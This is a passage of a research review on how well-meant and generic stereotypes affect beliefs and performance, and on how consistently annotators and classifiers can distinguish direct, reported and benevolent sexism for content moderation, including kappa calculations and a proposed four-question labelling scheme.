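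*Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, 2012) tested whether generic statements encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group share a deep and lasting nature that explains what they are like. The researchers invented a group called Zarpies, whose members varied in sex, race and age, so that nothing visible united them. Some four-year-olds and adults heard statements about Zarpies in general, while others heard statements about individual Zarpies. Those who heard the general statements were more likely to treat being a Zarpie as inborn and as determining how a person behaves.

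In a third study, parents who had been led to believe that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people made generic statements more often when they talked about Zarpies with their children. Adults who hold essentialist beliefs may thus pass them on through generic statements, even when the content is harmless.

In a preregistered study, *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Children whose parents used more generic statements about gender held more essentialist and stereotyped beliefs, even when the statements contradicted a stereotype. Benitez and colleagues suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!"

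This study is correlational, so the statements may not have caused the beliefs. The Zarpie experiments suggest another explanation. If essentialist parents use more generic statements, their children could be learning the beliefs from many other things those parents say and do.

Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, dispute how much generic statements imply. In their preregistered study, 240 American children aged 4 to 9 heard generic statements about an invented group, some describing biological properties and others cultural ones. The statements always led children to think that the properties were not accidental. But children aged 4 and 5 attributed the properties to upbringing, while older children attributed them to an inborn nature or upbringing, depending on the property.

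The premise therefore needs a small correction, because a generic statement suggests only that the group has the trait for some reason, and the reader supplies the reason. One reader of C could decide that women are born gentle, and another that families raise girls to be gentle. Both would be accepting a stereotype, but only the first would be accepting that the difference is natural.

### From athletic praise to biological difference

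The claim that favourable beliefs lead to unfavourable ones depends heavily on a single paper. In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) exposed participants to the stereotype that Black people are superior athletes, and compared them with people exposed to an unfavourable stereotype or to none.

According to the abstract of *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, the favourable stereotype was especially unlikely to arouse scepticism and more likely than either alternative to produce harmful beliefs about Black people, including the belief that group differences are biological. The paper reports four studies and a replication of one of them.

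Praise can do more damage than an insult, probably because people recognise an insult as prejudice and guard against it. Kay told Medical Xpress (2013) that favourable stereotypes are "especially adept at flying under the radar". A reader who believes that Black people are born athletes has accepted that race affects what people are like. Other supposed differences between the same groups then seem more believable, including ones the reader would have rejected if someone had stated them outright.

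The favourable stereotype differed in its effect from the neutral condition as well as from the unfavourable stereotype, so the praise itself seems to have had an effect. If it had differed only from the unfavourable stereotype, the insult might simply have made participants more careful in their responses.

The evidence is still thin. Medical Xpress describes one of the studies as a survey of 154 people. Even with only two groups, a study of that size would have a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is large for the effect of a brief text. Studies this small often exaggerate the effects they find, because smaller estimates don't reach statistical significance. The same researchers ran the replication and published it in the same paper.

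The stereotype in these studies may also be unusually likely to produce the result. Athletic ability is physical, so people are inclined to explain it biologically, and praise for Black athletes has long been associated with disparagement of Black people's intelligence. Gentleness may not work the same way. The equivalent experiment for C would test whether people who read that women are gentle become more likely to believe that women are bad at engineering.

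For gender, the nearest evidence comes from surveys. Sibley, Overall and Duckitt (2007), in *When Women Become More Hostilely Sexist toward their Gender*, questioned the same women at different times. Among women who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority and tradition, benevolent sexism predicted a later rise in hostile sexism. This is stronger evidence than a single survey because the benevolent attitudes were measured first. But the study measured attitudes the women already held, not the effect of reading a benevolent remark.

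Glick and colleagues found a close correlation between national averages of hostile and benevolent sexism across 19 countries. This is weaker evidence that well-meant stereotypes reinforce prejudice, because traditional family arrangements could produce both attitudes without either one leading to the other.

Siy and Cheryan (2016) found that Asian Americans and women who heard a favourable stereotype about their group tended to suspect the speaker of holding unfavourable ones too. They may be right, but their suspicion is evidence of how the remark feels to them, and the speaker's beliefs would need separate study.

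### Performance in tests

The best-known evidence of harm to the people described comes from *Insidious Dangers of Benevolent Sexism* (Dardenne, Dumont and Bollier, 2007). In four experiments, women heard or read a recruiter's hostile, benevolent or neutral remarks, then took a test as part of a simulated job selection. In a typical benevolent version, the recruiter said that the men on the team would help a woman settle in.

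Women performed worst after the benevolent remarks, though they found the benevolent context no less pleasant and were no less motivated. In the fourth experiment, the remarks gave women intrusive thoughts about their own competence, and these thoughts accounted for the drop in performance. Women can easily dismiss a hostile recruiter as sexist, but they may wonder why a considerate one thinks they need help.

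Praise can have a similar effect by raising expectations. Cheryan and Bodenhausen (2000), in *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, gave about 50 Asian American women a maths test after a questionnaire that drew attention to their ethnicity, their gender or themselves as individuals. Women who had been thinking about their ethnicity found it harder to concentrate and did worse, despite the stereotype that Asians are good at maths. The researchers concluded that these women had choked under the pressure.

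A year earlier, Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady (1999), in *Stereotype Susceptibility*, had found nearly the opposite. Asian American women in their study did better at maths after answering questions about their ethnicity. Cheryan and Bodenhausen drew attention to ethnicity more openly, which may have made the women in their study feel that others expected them to succeed. This could explain the different results, but researchers devised the explanation after two small studies, and it needs to be tested separately.

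Two replications in 2014, both with larger samples, give reason for caution about the study by Shih and colleagues. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello found the original pattern only after they excluded participants who didn't know the stereotypes, and Moon and Roeder did not find it at all. Effects of unfavourable stereotypes have also been hard to replicate. In a preregistered experiment with more than 2,000 Dutch secondary school pupils, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) found no overall effect of a reminder about gender and maths on girls' scores.

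None of these replications repeated the job selection experiments, and a condescending recruiter may well affect people more than a line in a questionnaire. But the general claim that a brief reminder of a stereotype changes test scores has become much less secure since 2007. The experiments by Dardenne and colleagues also predate preregistration in psychology, so they need a large preregistered replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

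Research with children is consistent with the job selection experiments. New America reproduces an account of an experiment in which children played a game and then a harder round of it. Scores fell by 12.8% among children who heard between rounds that the other gender was good at the game, compared with 2.9% among those who heard nothing. Scores stayed about the same when an adult praised an individual child. Praise for one group, such as "Boys are good at this game", can therefore affect people it doesn't mention, as C might affect a man who prides himself on his patience.

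### Feelings and willingness to act

Favourable stereotypes often irritate the people they describe. *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (Siy and Cheryan, 2013) reports five studies of how Asian Americans and women respond to remarks such as "Asians are good at math" or "women are nurturing" from someone outside the group. Compared with those who heard no stereotype, US-born Asian Americans and women who heard one felt worse and thought less of the speaker. They felt the speaker had lumped them together with the rest of their group.

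Reactions varied by culture. People who saw themselves mainly as independent individuals reacted more negatively to well-meant stereotypes than people who saw themselves mainly in relation to others. Findings from the United States may therefore overstate how unwelcome such remarks are elsewhere.

Benevolence can also make inequality look acceptable. In *Yet Another Dark Side of Chivalry*, Becker and Wright (2011) had women read benevolent, hostile or neutral statements and then measured how willing they were to take part in collective action against gender inequality. Benevolent statements made women less willing, and hostile statements made them more willing. The benevolent statements had made relations between the sexes seem fairer and being a woman seem more advantageous.

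This finding fits the wider argument better than any other finding on harm, because it connects kind remarks with the persistence of inequality. It also implies that hostile posts can mobilise their targets, which doesn't justify leaving them up but makes harms harder to rank. On this account, a platform that removed all hostile posts but no benevolent ones would be removing the kind that provokes resistance.

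Across countries, Glick and colleagues found that where men scored higher on benevolent sexism, United Nations indices tended to show more inequality between women and men in areas such as income and political office. But with only 19 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.46 or stronger to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and other differences between countries, such as wealth and religion, could explain the pattern. Inequality could also shape attitudes, since women who depend on men for income have more reason to value men's protection.

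### Benefits that recipients report

Some people like well-meant stereotypes even when they notice the condescension. Gul and Kupfer (2019), in *Benevolent Sexism and Mate Preferences*, found that women rated benevolently sexist men as more attractive than other men, but also as more patronising. The women seem to have taken the men's attitudes as a sign that the men were willing to invest in a relationship. A woman can reasonably decide to accept some condescension in return for an offer of protection.

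Favourable stereotypes can also raise confidence or give people a source of pride. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported on a review by Alexander Czopp, Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan, who concluded that favourable stereotypes can have some good effects, but their effects between people and between groups are mostly negative. Two of the three reviewers had run several of the central experiments, so they were experts but were partly assessing their own work.

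These benefits are compatible with harm, because a remark can please the person who hears it and still make inequality easier to accept. Becker and Wright's explanation depends on women seeing some advantage in benevolent stereotypes. But the benefits give moderators a reason not to treat every such remark as an injury to its target, and to listen to the people described, who may disagree about whether C is an insult.

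### Why kind remarks meet less resistance

Barreto and Ellemers (2005), in *The Burden of Benevolent Sexism*, asked people to judge someone who had expressed either hostile or benevolent views of women. People were less likely to call the benevolent person sexist, partly because he didn't match their idea of a sexist. They also liked him better and felt less angry.

Chestnut and Markman found similar tolerance for wording like D's. They showed 384 adults one sentence each and asked how biased it was against the gender it mentioned first, from -100 (definitely not biased) to 100 (definitely biased). "Girls do not do as well as boys at math" and its reverse averaged 55. Well-meant comparisons like D's averaged -44, so readers thought them unbiased, though less clearly so than "girls and boys do equally well" and its reverse, which averaged -71.

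Siy and Cheryan note that over recent decades, norms against expressing prejudice have led people to voice unfavourable stereotypes less often but have had little effect on favourable ones, because people regard them as praise.

Alt, Chaney and Shih (2019), in *"But That Was Meant to Be a Compliment!"*, found that observers judged members of racial minorities more harshly for confronting a favourable stereotype than an unfavourable one. Anyone who replies to C by pointing out the stereotype risks looking ungrateful.

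A platform that relies on user reports will therefore probably receive far fewer about C than about A. The small number of complaints would be weak evidence that C is harmless, because readers may not have noticed the stereotype or may not have thought it worth reporting. It would be equally weak evidence of hidden harm, because people also rarely object to innocuous remarks.

### From an experiment to a single post

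Most of these experiments measured a reaction within minutes of a prominent statement. Participants in the maths studies read three versions of the same comparison in one short paragraph and then had to choose between girls and boys. Someone scrolling past D sees it once, among posts on other subjects, and nobody asks about it afterwards. The effect of one post on one reader is bound to be smaller and may disappear by the next day.

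The samples were also narrow. Chestnut and Markman paid online participants 25 cents each to answer a single question. The children in their later study, whom they met at museums around San Francisco, were mainly from middle-class and upper-middle-class families. Nearly all the studies of comparisons were done in the United States and in English. Word order works differently in other languages, so a moderation team should not assume that a translation of D carries the same implication.

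Small effects could add up through repetition. *Maladaptive but malleable* reports one cross-sectional study and two longitudinal studies, with a total of 872 children aged 4 and 5. Everyday language that implies scientists are a special kind of person contributed to stereotypes about gender and science, especially among girls. Subtle changes to that language disrupted the stereotypes, and the effect lasted. There is little other evidence here that wording has lasting effects. But the wording concerned scientists and didn't mention gender, and the children were much younger than most people on a social network.

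If thousands of mildly condescending posts reinforce a stereotype, thousands of encouraging ones may weaken it, and a post such as D could be both condescending and encouraging. None of the experiments compared girls who read D with girls who read only an unanswered claim that girls can't do maths, so nobody knows whether a clumsy defence is worse than leaving the claim unanswered.

The choice of comparison also affects what a platform should do. In the maths experiment, people who read D's wording were more likely to favour boys than people who read "girls and boys do equally well", but about as likely as people who read nothing. This supports advising people to reword D, but not removing it. The experiments by Kay and colleagues suggest that readers would be better off without a favourable generalisation like C, but only if results about Black athletes carry over to women engineers.

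### Which premises stand

The premise about inference has the strongest support. Separate teams have found in both adults and children that the order of a comparison changes which group people consider naturally better, and several of the studies were preregistered. The claim is weaker for generic statements, which suggest that a trait is not accidental but don't always lead people to conclude that it is inborn.

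People also probably challenge kind stereotypes less than hostile ones. Studies of how people judge sentences, speakers and those who object all support this, although some readers notice the implication and discount it.

The evidence of harm to the people described is mixed. Favourable stereotypes annoy many Americans who hear them about their own group, and benevolent statements can reduce women's willingness to act against inequality. The effects on test performance are much less certain, and claims about them should wait for larger replications.

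The weakest premise is that favourable beliefs lead to unfavourable ones. This is plausible, but its experimental support comes mainly from one set of studies about one stereotype. Without it, the other premises still support the conclusion that well-meant remarks can preserve stereotypes and sometimes discourage or irritate their targets, but they don't establish that someone who reads post C will think worse of women.

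## How consistently annotators can tell the categories apart

A rule that protects reports of prejudice, or treats kind stereotypes differently from hostile ones, works only if annotators apply the labels consistently. If one trained annotator labels post B "reported" and another labels it "direct", how the post is moderated depends on who read it.

Published agreement figures range from strong to little better than chance. They vary partly because researchers measured agreement in different ways, and partly because some lists of labels make annotators choose between two correct answers.

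### How kappa works

The simplest measure is the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high for a bad reason, because two people who label nearly everything "not sexist" will agree most of the time by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random while keeping their overall proportions of each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

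Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts:

| | Annotator 2: sexist | Annotator 2: not sexist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: sexist** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Annotator 1: not sexist** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators agreed on 90 of the 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each called 10% of the posts sexist. By chance, both would say "sexist" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "not sexist" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This lower figure is fair, because the annotators agreed on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them called sexist.

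If each annotator had called half of the posts sexist and they had still disagreed on ten, expected agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of posts as well as on the annotators.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and larger teams often average it over all pairs. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement across a whole group at once, using everyone's pooled label proportions. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, works when posts have different numbers of labels and can count labels that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement.

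### Published figures

| Material | What annotators decided | Annotators per item | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French tweets | Sexist content, non-sexist or no decision | 5 | Cohen's kappa, averaged | 0.72 |
| French tweets | The same, with sexist content split into direct, descriptive and reporting | 5 | Cohen's kappa, averaged | 0.71 |
| Austrian comments | Sexist or not | 2 to 8 | Cohen's kappa, averaged | 0.64 |
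| Austrian comments | Sexism from 0 to 4 | 2 to 8 | Cohen's kappa, averaged | 0.39 |
| Romanian tweets | Type of sexism, offensive only, or neither | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.45 |
| EXIST memes | Sexist or not | 6 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.28 |
| EXIST memes | Author's intention | 6 | Fleiss' kappa | about 0.19 |

The French figures are the most encouraging evidence that annotators can tell reports from direct expressions. Chiril and colleagues trained five master's students in communication and gender on 300 tweets, then had all five label the same 1,000. Kappa hardly fell when the students also had to identify the kind of sexist content, so they seem to have rarely confused reports with the other kinds. But the result provides almost no evidence about tweets that address their target, because only about four of the 1,000 were labelled "direct" if the sample resembled the whole corpus.

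The Romanian figure, which looks much worse, comes from a different task. Höfels and colleagues also had their ten students decide whether non-sexist tweets were offensive, and 48% of the disagreements settled by majority vote were over that decision. Another 10% were between "non-sexist" and "direct", as with "Good evening beautiful!", and 9% were between "non-sexist" and "descriptive". The students also had less practice, with an orientation session, a quiz and 50 sample tweets, although they met regularly to discuss problems.

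The students did disagree about which tweets were reports in the Romanian data. They used the "reporting" label 807 times, but only 219 tweets received it as their final label. If all three students had agreed on each of those tweets, that would account for only 657 uses, so they must also have applied the label to some tweets that received a different final label.

The balance of labels also differs. About a third of the French tweets have sexist content, against a tenth of the Romanian ones, and rare labels tend to lower kappa. This effect is clearest in a collection of 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained research assistants labelled for hate speech. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 and, for the same labels, a version adjusted for imbalance of 0.67. The adjusted figure is higher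 because it gives annotators credit for agreeing on the many posts that are plainly not hateful.

The choice of statistic matters as much for the Austrian comments. On the five-point scale, Krenn and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64. Ordinary Cohen's kappa treats ratings of 1 and 2 as a complete disagreement, while this form of alpha takes the order of the scale into account. Annotators who agree that a comment is sexist but differ by one point on its severity therefore get a low kappa but a fairly high alpha.

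The lowest agreement figures come from memes. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026) reports that the six annotators split evenly on whether a meme was sexist for 614 of 3,984 memes from the EXIST competition, or 15%. Memes are probably harder to label than tweets because the point often lies in a joke that connects a picture to a caption. Annotators can also disagree because EXIST counts a meme that criticises sexism as "sexist" at the first level, a rule some may forget.

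These numbers are therefore a poor guide to which team did the better job. They do support the narrower conclusion that well-trained annotators with clear definitions can recognise a report of sexism in a tweet. None of them measures agreement on a "benevolent" label or shows whether annotators can tell reports from direct expressions when the prejudice concerns migrants, religion or disability.

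### When two labels are both correct

Suppose a team asks its annotators to choose one label per post from "direct", "reported", "benevolent" and "none". Post E, "My manager says women are too kind for engineering", fits both "reported", which describes whose claim it is, and "benevolent", which describes its tone. An annotator who understands E perfectly still has to guess which label the team wants.

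If three of six annotators choose "reported" and three choose "benevolent", only 6 of the 15 possible pairs agree. The team would record 40% agreement on a post that all six had read in the same way. More training wouldn't solve this unless it included an arbitrary rule, such as "reported" always taking priority. That rule would raise kappa by discarding the information that the reported remark sounded kind.

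The Romanian list has a milder form of the same fault, because a tweet can be both sexist and offensive but the students had to choose one label. The French labels have no "benevolent" category, which avoids the clash over E but leaves annotators no way to record how E differs from B.

### Four questions instead of one list

A better scheme asks a separate question about each property:

1. **Is there a stereotype?** Annotators answer yes if the post states, assumes, reports or denies that members of a group share a trait.
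2. **Who is committed to it?** The answer can be the writer, someone the writer mentions, both or nobody in the post.
3. **What stance does the writer take?** The writer may endorse the stereotype, reject it or give no sign either way.
4. **Is it favourable or hostile?** Annotators judge how an ordinary reader would take the stereotype as worded, whoever it comes from.

Each question also needs an "unclear" option. The team can then work out the category from the answers:

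| Post | Stereotype | Who is committed | Writer's stance | Favourable or hostile | Resulting category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Women can't do engineering." | Yes | Writer | Endorses | Hostile | Direct expression |
| B: "My manager told me women can't do engineering." | Yes | Manager | No sign | Hostile | Reported prejudice |
| C: "Women bring a gentleness to engineering that men lack." | Yes | Writer | Endorses | Favourable | Benevolent stereotype |
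| D: "Girls are just as good at maths as boys." | Yes, that girls are worse | Nobody in the post | Rejects | Hostile | Counterspeech or a mild loaded defence |
| E: "My manager says women are too kind for engineering." | Yes | Manager | No sign | Favourable | Reported benevolent stereotype |
| F: "'Women can't do engineering.' Just quoting, but he has a point." | Yes | The quoted man and the writer | Endorses | Hostile | Direct expression containing a report |

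Annotators no longer have to choose between categories for E. B and E differ only in their last answer, as do A and C, and this matches the actual difference within each pair. F is labelled with the same stance as A, so its quotation marks can't move it into the exempt category.

The second and third questions overlap, since a writer who is committed to a stereotype also endorses it. The third is still needed to separate a writer who rejects a remark from one who merely passes it on. Because of the overlap, the annotation form can immediately flag an error when an annotator marks a writer as both committed to a claim and rejecting it.

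Post D remains hard to label because its writer denies the stereotype in words that may still depend on it. One annotator may answer only about the denied stereotype, as in the table, while another may think the writer takes boys' talent for granted. The scheme doesn't settle this disagreement, but annotators can trace it to the second question. If such disagreements are common, a team could add an instruction about comparisons, or a fifth question about whether the wording makes one group the standard.

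Asking annotators separate questions takes longer than asking for a single label and gives them more chances to disagree. If annotators agreed on each of four questions for 90% of posts, and disagreements on different questions were unrelated, they would give the same four answers for only about 66% of posts. A single label can hide this difficulty, but annotators still have to make most of the same judgements to choose one.

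Agreement may be low even when annotators answer separate questions. For the EXIST memes, they judged the author's intention separately from whether the meme was sexist, and kappa was still only about 0.19. Nobody has yet compared this four-question scheme with a single list on the same posts, though the experiment would be useful and take little effort. A team that runs it should report agreement for each question, because a high average could hide low agreement on the question that decides whether a post is removed.

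### Does disagreement mean error?

Annotators will disagree about some posts however well a team designs its questions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that how the team should respond depends on what the labels are for. Under descriptive guidelines, which invite annotators' own opinions, a disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion. Under prescriptive guidelines, which set one rule for everyone, it means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets whose makers never chose between the two approaches, because the labels then represent neither a range of opinion nor a consistent policy.

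Researchers tested the effect of instructions by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
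| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The control group had a definition and a question about criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Annotators given a one-sentence definition of "benevolent stereotype" will probably fall back on their own views too.

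High agreement doesn't make labels correct, because guidelines that classed every quotation as hate speech could also have produced a kappa of 0.78. Röttger and colleagues accept that somebody has to choose the rule, and that the choice can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. One safeguard they see is that outsiders can read written guidelines and challenge them.

Descriptive labelling has its own problem because a handful of annotators can't represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

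### Whether stereotypes have a right answer

*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that researchers have been too quick to call this kind of labelling subjective. Stereotypes are shared beliefs, and psychologists can catalogue the ones that circulate in a given society. Whether a sentence contains one therefore has a right answer for a given time and place, regardless of how any one reader feels. Offence is different because only the reader knows how offended she is. On this view, much of the recorded disagreement about sexism is disagreement about offence, and annotators should label the two separately.

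The argument matters most for posts like C, which express favourable stereotypes. Cercas Curry and colleagues expect annotators to miss these stereotypes because they seem harmless, and add that people avoid applying a label such as "sexist" to a statement they agree with. If eight of ten annotators see nothing wrong with C, a descriptive approach records that most people accept it. Cercas Curry and colleagues would say that the eight have overlooked a well-known stereotype about women.

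They also doubt that training can replace experience. They cite Larimore and colleagues (2021), who found white annotators much less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They advise recruiting people with relevant experience and letting annotators indicate when they lack it. Otherwise, a majority vote can override the few annotators who recognised the problem.

The argument is convincing about which stereotypes exist but less so about whether a particular sentence invokes one. Annotators may all know the stereotype that girls are bad at maths and still disagree about whether D relies on it. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that the borders between categories are fuzzy and that a comprehensive scheme may be impossible in practice. A global platform also has to decide which society's stereotypes count. Experiencing a prejudice doesn't guarantee recognising it,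 since women in the 19-country study of sexism accepted benevolent statements far more readily than hostile ones.

Their separation of stereotype from offence is still worth adopting. The Austrian scale mixes the two, because its higher scores depend on how uncomfortable a comment makes the annotator feel. Annotators agreed much more on whether comments were sexist than on the exact score. Cercas Curry and colleagues would predict this, although Cohen's kappa often falls when annotators have more options.

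For moderation, a sensible compromise is to use prescriptive guidelines for the four questions above and then add a descriptive one, "How offensive do you find this post?" Platforms can use the first four answers to support a rule about removal, and the fifth to see which users a post is likely to upset, without letting those users' reactions decide whether it contains a stereotype.

### Soft labels

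Soft labels can preserve disagreement by recording the spread of annotators' answers. In EXIST 2026, the latest round of the competition, organisers give each meme a soft label for whether it is sexist. They also give it a hard "yes" or "no" label if more than three of its six annotators agree. They leave out evenly split memes when they score systems on hard labels. Systems scored on soft labels have to predict what share of annotators gave each answer.

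This keeps the most disputed memes from being dropped, but six annotators give only a rough estimate of wider opinion. If exactly half of all potential annotators considered a meme sexist, a random six would split evenly less than a third of the time. More than a fifth of the time, at least five of the six would agree, and the soft label would wrongly suggest near-consensus.

A soft label also doesn't show why annotators differed. Under a single list, E might get 0.5 for "reported" and 0.5 for "benevolent" even though everyone understood it. A joke that half the annotators found sexist and half found harmless would be split just as evenly. Soft labels are therefore more informative when each one belongs to a separate question. For E, they would show full agreement on the manager's commitment and on the kind tone of his remark.

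### Annotators' own stereotypes

Some disagreement between annotators reflects what they think of the group in the post. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent typical members of eight groups were, including women, immigrants, Muslims and Jews. The first three ratings made up a warmth score, and intelligence was the only measure of competence. The participants then labelled 56 Gab posts about these groups as hate speech or not.

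People who considered a group more competent labelled more posts about it as hateful. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, so someone who gave a group the highest rating would apply about 23% more than someone who gave it the lowest. Each extra point was also associated with about 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Ratings of warmth were not significantly associated with either result.

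This pattern is worrying for condescending posts because the groups that attract pity are by definition those that people regard as less able, and annotators who share that view may be slower to notice an attack on them. But the study measured hate speech rather than benevolent stereotypes, and it did not include older or disabled people. The researchers also chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the effect may be smaller for clear cases. They did not manipulate participants' beliefs, so something else, such as political outlook, could have influenced both the participants' ratings and their labels.

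Training annotators may not remove the problem. In the 2021 version of the paper, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues examined the research assistants' labels for the full Gab collection. They had no stereotype ratings from the assistants, so they estimated each group's stereotype from how closely its name is associated with words for warmth and competence in ordinary English text. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups whose names were less closely associated with warmth or competence.

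In this collection, however, the majority was less likely to label a post hateful if it was about a group associated with competence, the opposite of the first result. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators don't regard high-status groups as typical targets of hate. A simpler explanation is that Gab users may write worse things about some groups than about others. The first study is better evidence of bias because all participants judged the same posts.

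### Eye movements, heart rate and brain activity

The organisers of EXIST 2026 tried to avoid relying on conscious judgement. They supplied sensor recordings of people looking at the memes, hoping to capture reactions that annotators don't report. The people wore eye-tracking glasses, a heart-rate watch and an EEG headset, which measures electrical activity in the brain.

Arcos and colleagues describe recordings from 16 people, eight with eye-tracking and eight with EEG. On average, viewers spent 13.7 seconds on non-sexist memes, 15.8 on directly sexist ones and 17.6 on those that condemned sexism. The number of points they fixed their gaze on increased in the same order. Heart rate showed no significant effect.

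The longer viewing times may reflect how complicated the memes were rather than a response to sexism. Arcos and colleagues did not control for complexity, and a meme that criticises sexism may have more text to read. Viewing times also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 9 to 12 seconds, so a single viewing time is very weak evidence about a meme.

Adding the signals to a classifier that already used the text and image helped slightly. Arcos and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen sexist meme higher than a randomly chosen non-sexist one. It rose from 0.768 to 0.794. For telling direct from condemning memes, it rose from 0.628 to 0.655, still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The largest gain they highlight, 26% on another measure, was for a category with only 51 clear examples.

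In the 2026 competition, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) found less in the EEG data. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* reports no significant difference in summary measures of brain activity between sexist and non-sexist memes. The difference for intention was statistically significant but accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The team therefore left the signals out of their system, which still came first in one of the three meme tasks when scored on soft labels. They didn't test eye movements or heart rate, and their analysis could detect only simple, linear patterns. The more flexible model that Arcos and colleagues used may have picked up a real pattern that these tests missed.

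Even a reliable signal would be hard to use in moderation, because people wearing sensors would have to look at each new meme before the classifier could use the signal. The signals also can't be used to separate A from B, which differ in whether the writer is committed to the claim. A woman's pulse may react just as strongly to her colleague's account of a sexist manager as to the manager's own post.

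### Missing context

Some posts have no clear label because annotators lack context. The Austrian moderators judged every comment without its thread. One read "sie müssen echt hübsch sein", or "they must be really pretty". The guidelines class it as not sexist, since "sie" need not refer to women and the tone is unknown. Another, about reaching in from below to "take out batteries", might be a sexual joke or might be meant literally. It also counts as not sexist, although Krenn and colleagues call it a difficult case. This policy avoids punishing people for things they may not have meant, but it will miss insults that depend on the previous comment.

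A Romanian example shows how annotators fill such gaps. Three students read the tweet "Yeah... I hope they're just busy and not in trouble". One could not decide, one labelled it "descriptive" sexism and one "direct" sexism. Höfels and colleagues found nothing sexist in it and gave it a label that none of the three had chosen, so neither a majority vote nor a soft label would have produced that answer.

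Annotators especially need to see the thread when they label reports and counterspeech, because an earlier message can change the right label for A or D. Without the thread, they have to guess the answers to the scheme's second and third questions.

Knowing who wrote a post can also help annotators judge the writer's stance. "Women can't do engineering, obviously" is probably sarcastic if it comes from a woman who posts photographs of bridges she designed. But showing annotators the writer's identity gives them another chance to apply their own stereotypes, and it exposes users' personal details. One solution is to have annotators answer first without the profile, then show it only if they marked the writer's stance as unclear. Comparing the two answers would show how often identity changes the label.

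Posts with images can be hard to label, even when annotators can see the image. The French team removed its "no decision" tweets, about 8% of those it had labelled, in some cases because the sexism was only in a picture, so the remaining corpus is somewhat easier than the posts a platform has to moderate. Among the memes, Arcos and colleagues discuss a picture of a well-known female politician with a Spanish caption asking whether women should have power only to act like Thatcher. They read it as ridicule of women in power. Another reader could take it as a complaint about one politician's record, and seeing the picture doesn't settle which reading is right.

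None of these projects had annotators label the same posts with and without context, so it is unknown how much context would improve agreement. The "unclear" label is more useful if annotators also record what they are missing, such as the thread, the writer's identity or the image. This separates posts that a moderator can resolve in seconds by looking up the thread from jokes that may stay ambiguous even after reading the whole conversation.

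## What the categories do to trained classifiers

Suppose a classifier reproduces the French annotators' "sexist content" label with 100% precision and recall. It flags 4,047 of the 11,834 tweets that Chiril and colleagues labelled, but 3,222 of those flagged (79.6%) are reports of sexism, which the researchers want platforms to leave up. If a platform removes every flagged tweet, only 825 of the removals are justified, and it takes down 29% of the tweets it should have kept.

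Better technology can't solve this, because the classifier is already perfect. The developer has to change the label.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to other collections, because the French team's search for testimony hashtags probably inflated the share of reports. In the Romanian corpus, reports would make up only 6% of what a perfect detector flags. On a real platform, the share probably rises whenever a scandal or campaign prompts people to describe what happened to them. A classifier trained on the merged label would do the most damage at those times, because it would flag their reports.

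### The French experiments of 2020

Chiril and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate reports from other sexist tweets. They used BERT, an early language model that Google released in 2018, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do. They trained it on 9,451 tweets and tested it on the other 2,383. The "sexist" class combines tweets that address a woman with tweets that make claims about women.

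The F-score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either of them is low. The best model with three classes scored as follows:

| Class | Test tweets | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sexist | 1,532 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Reporting | 663 | 0.633 | 0.703 | 0.666 |
| Sexist | 188 | 0.532 | 0.392 | 0.452 |

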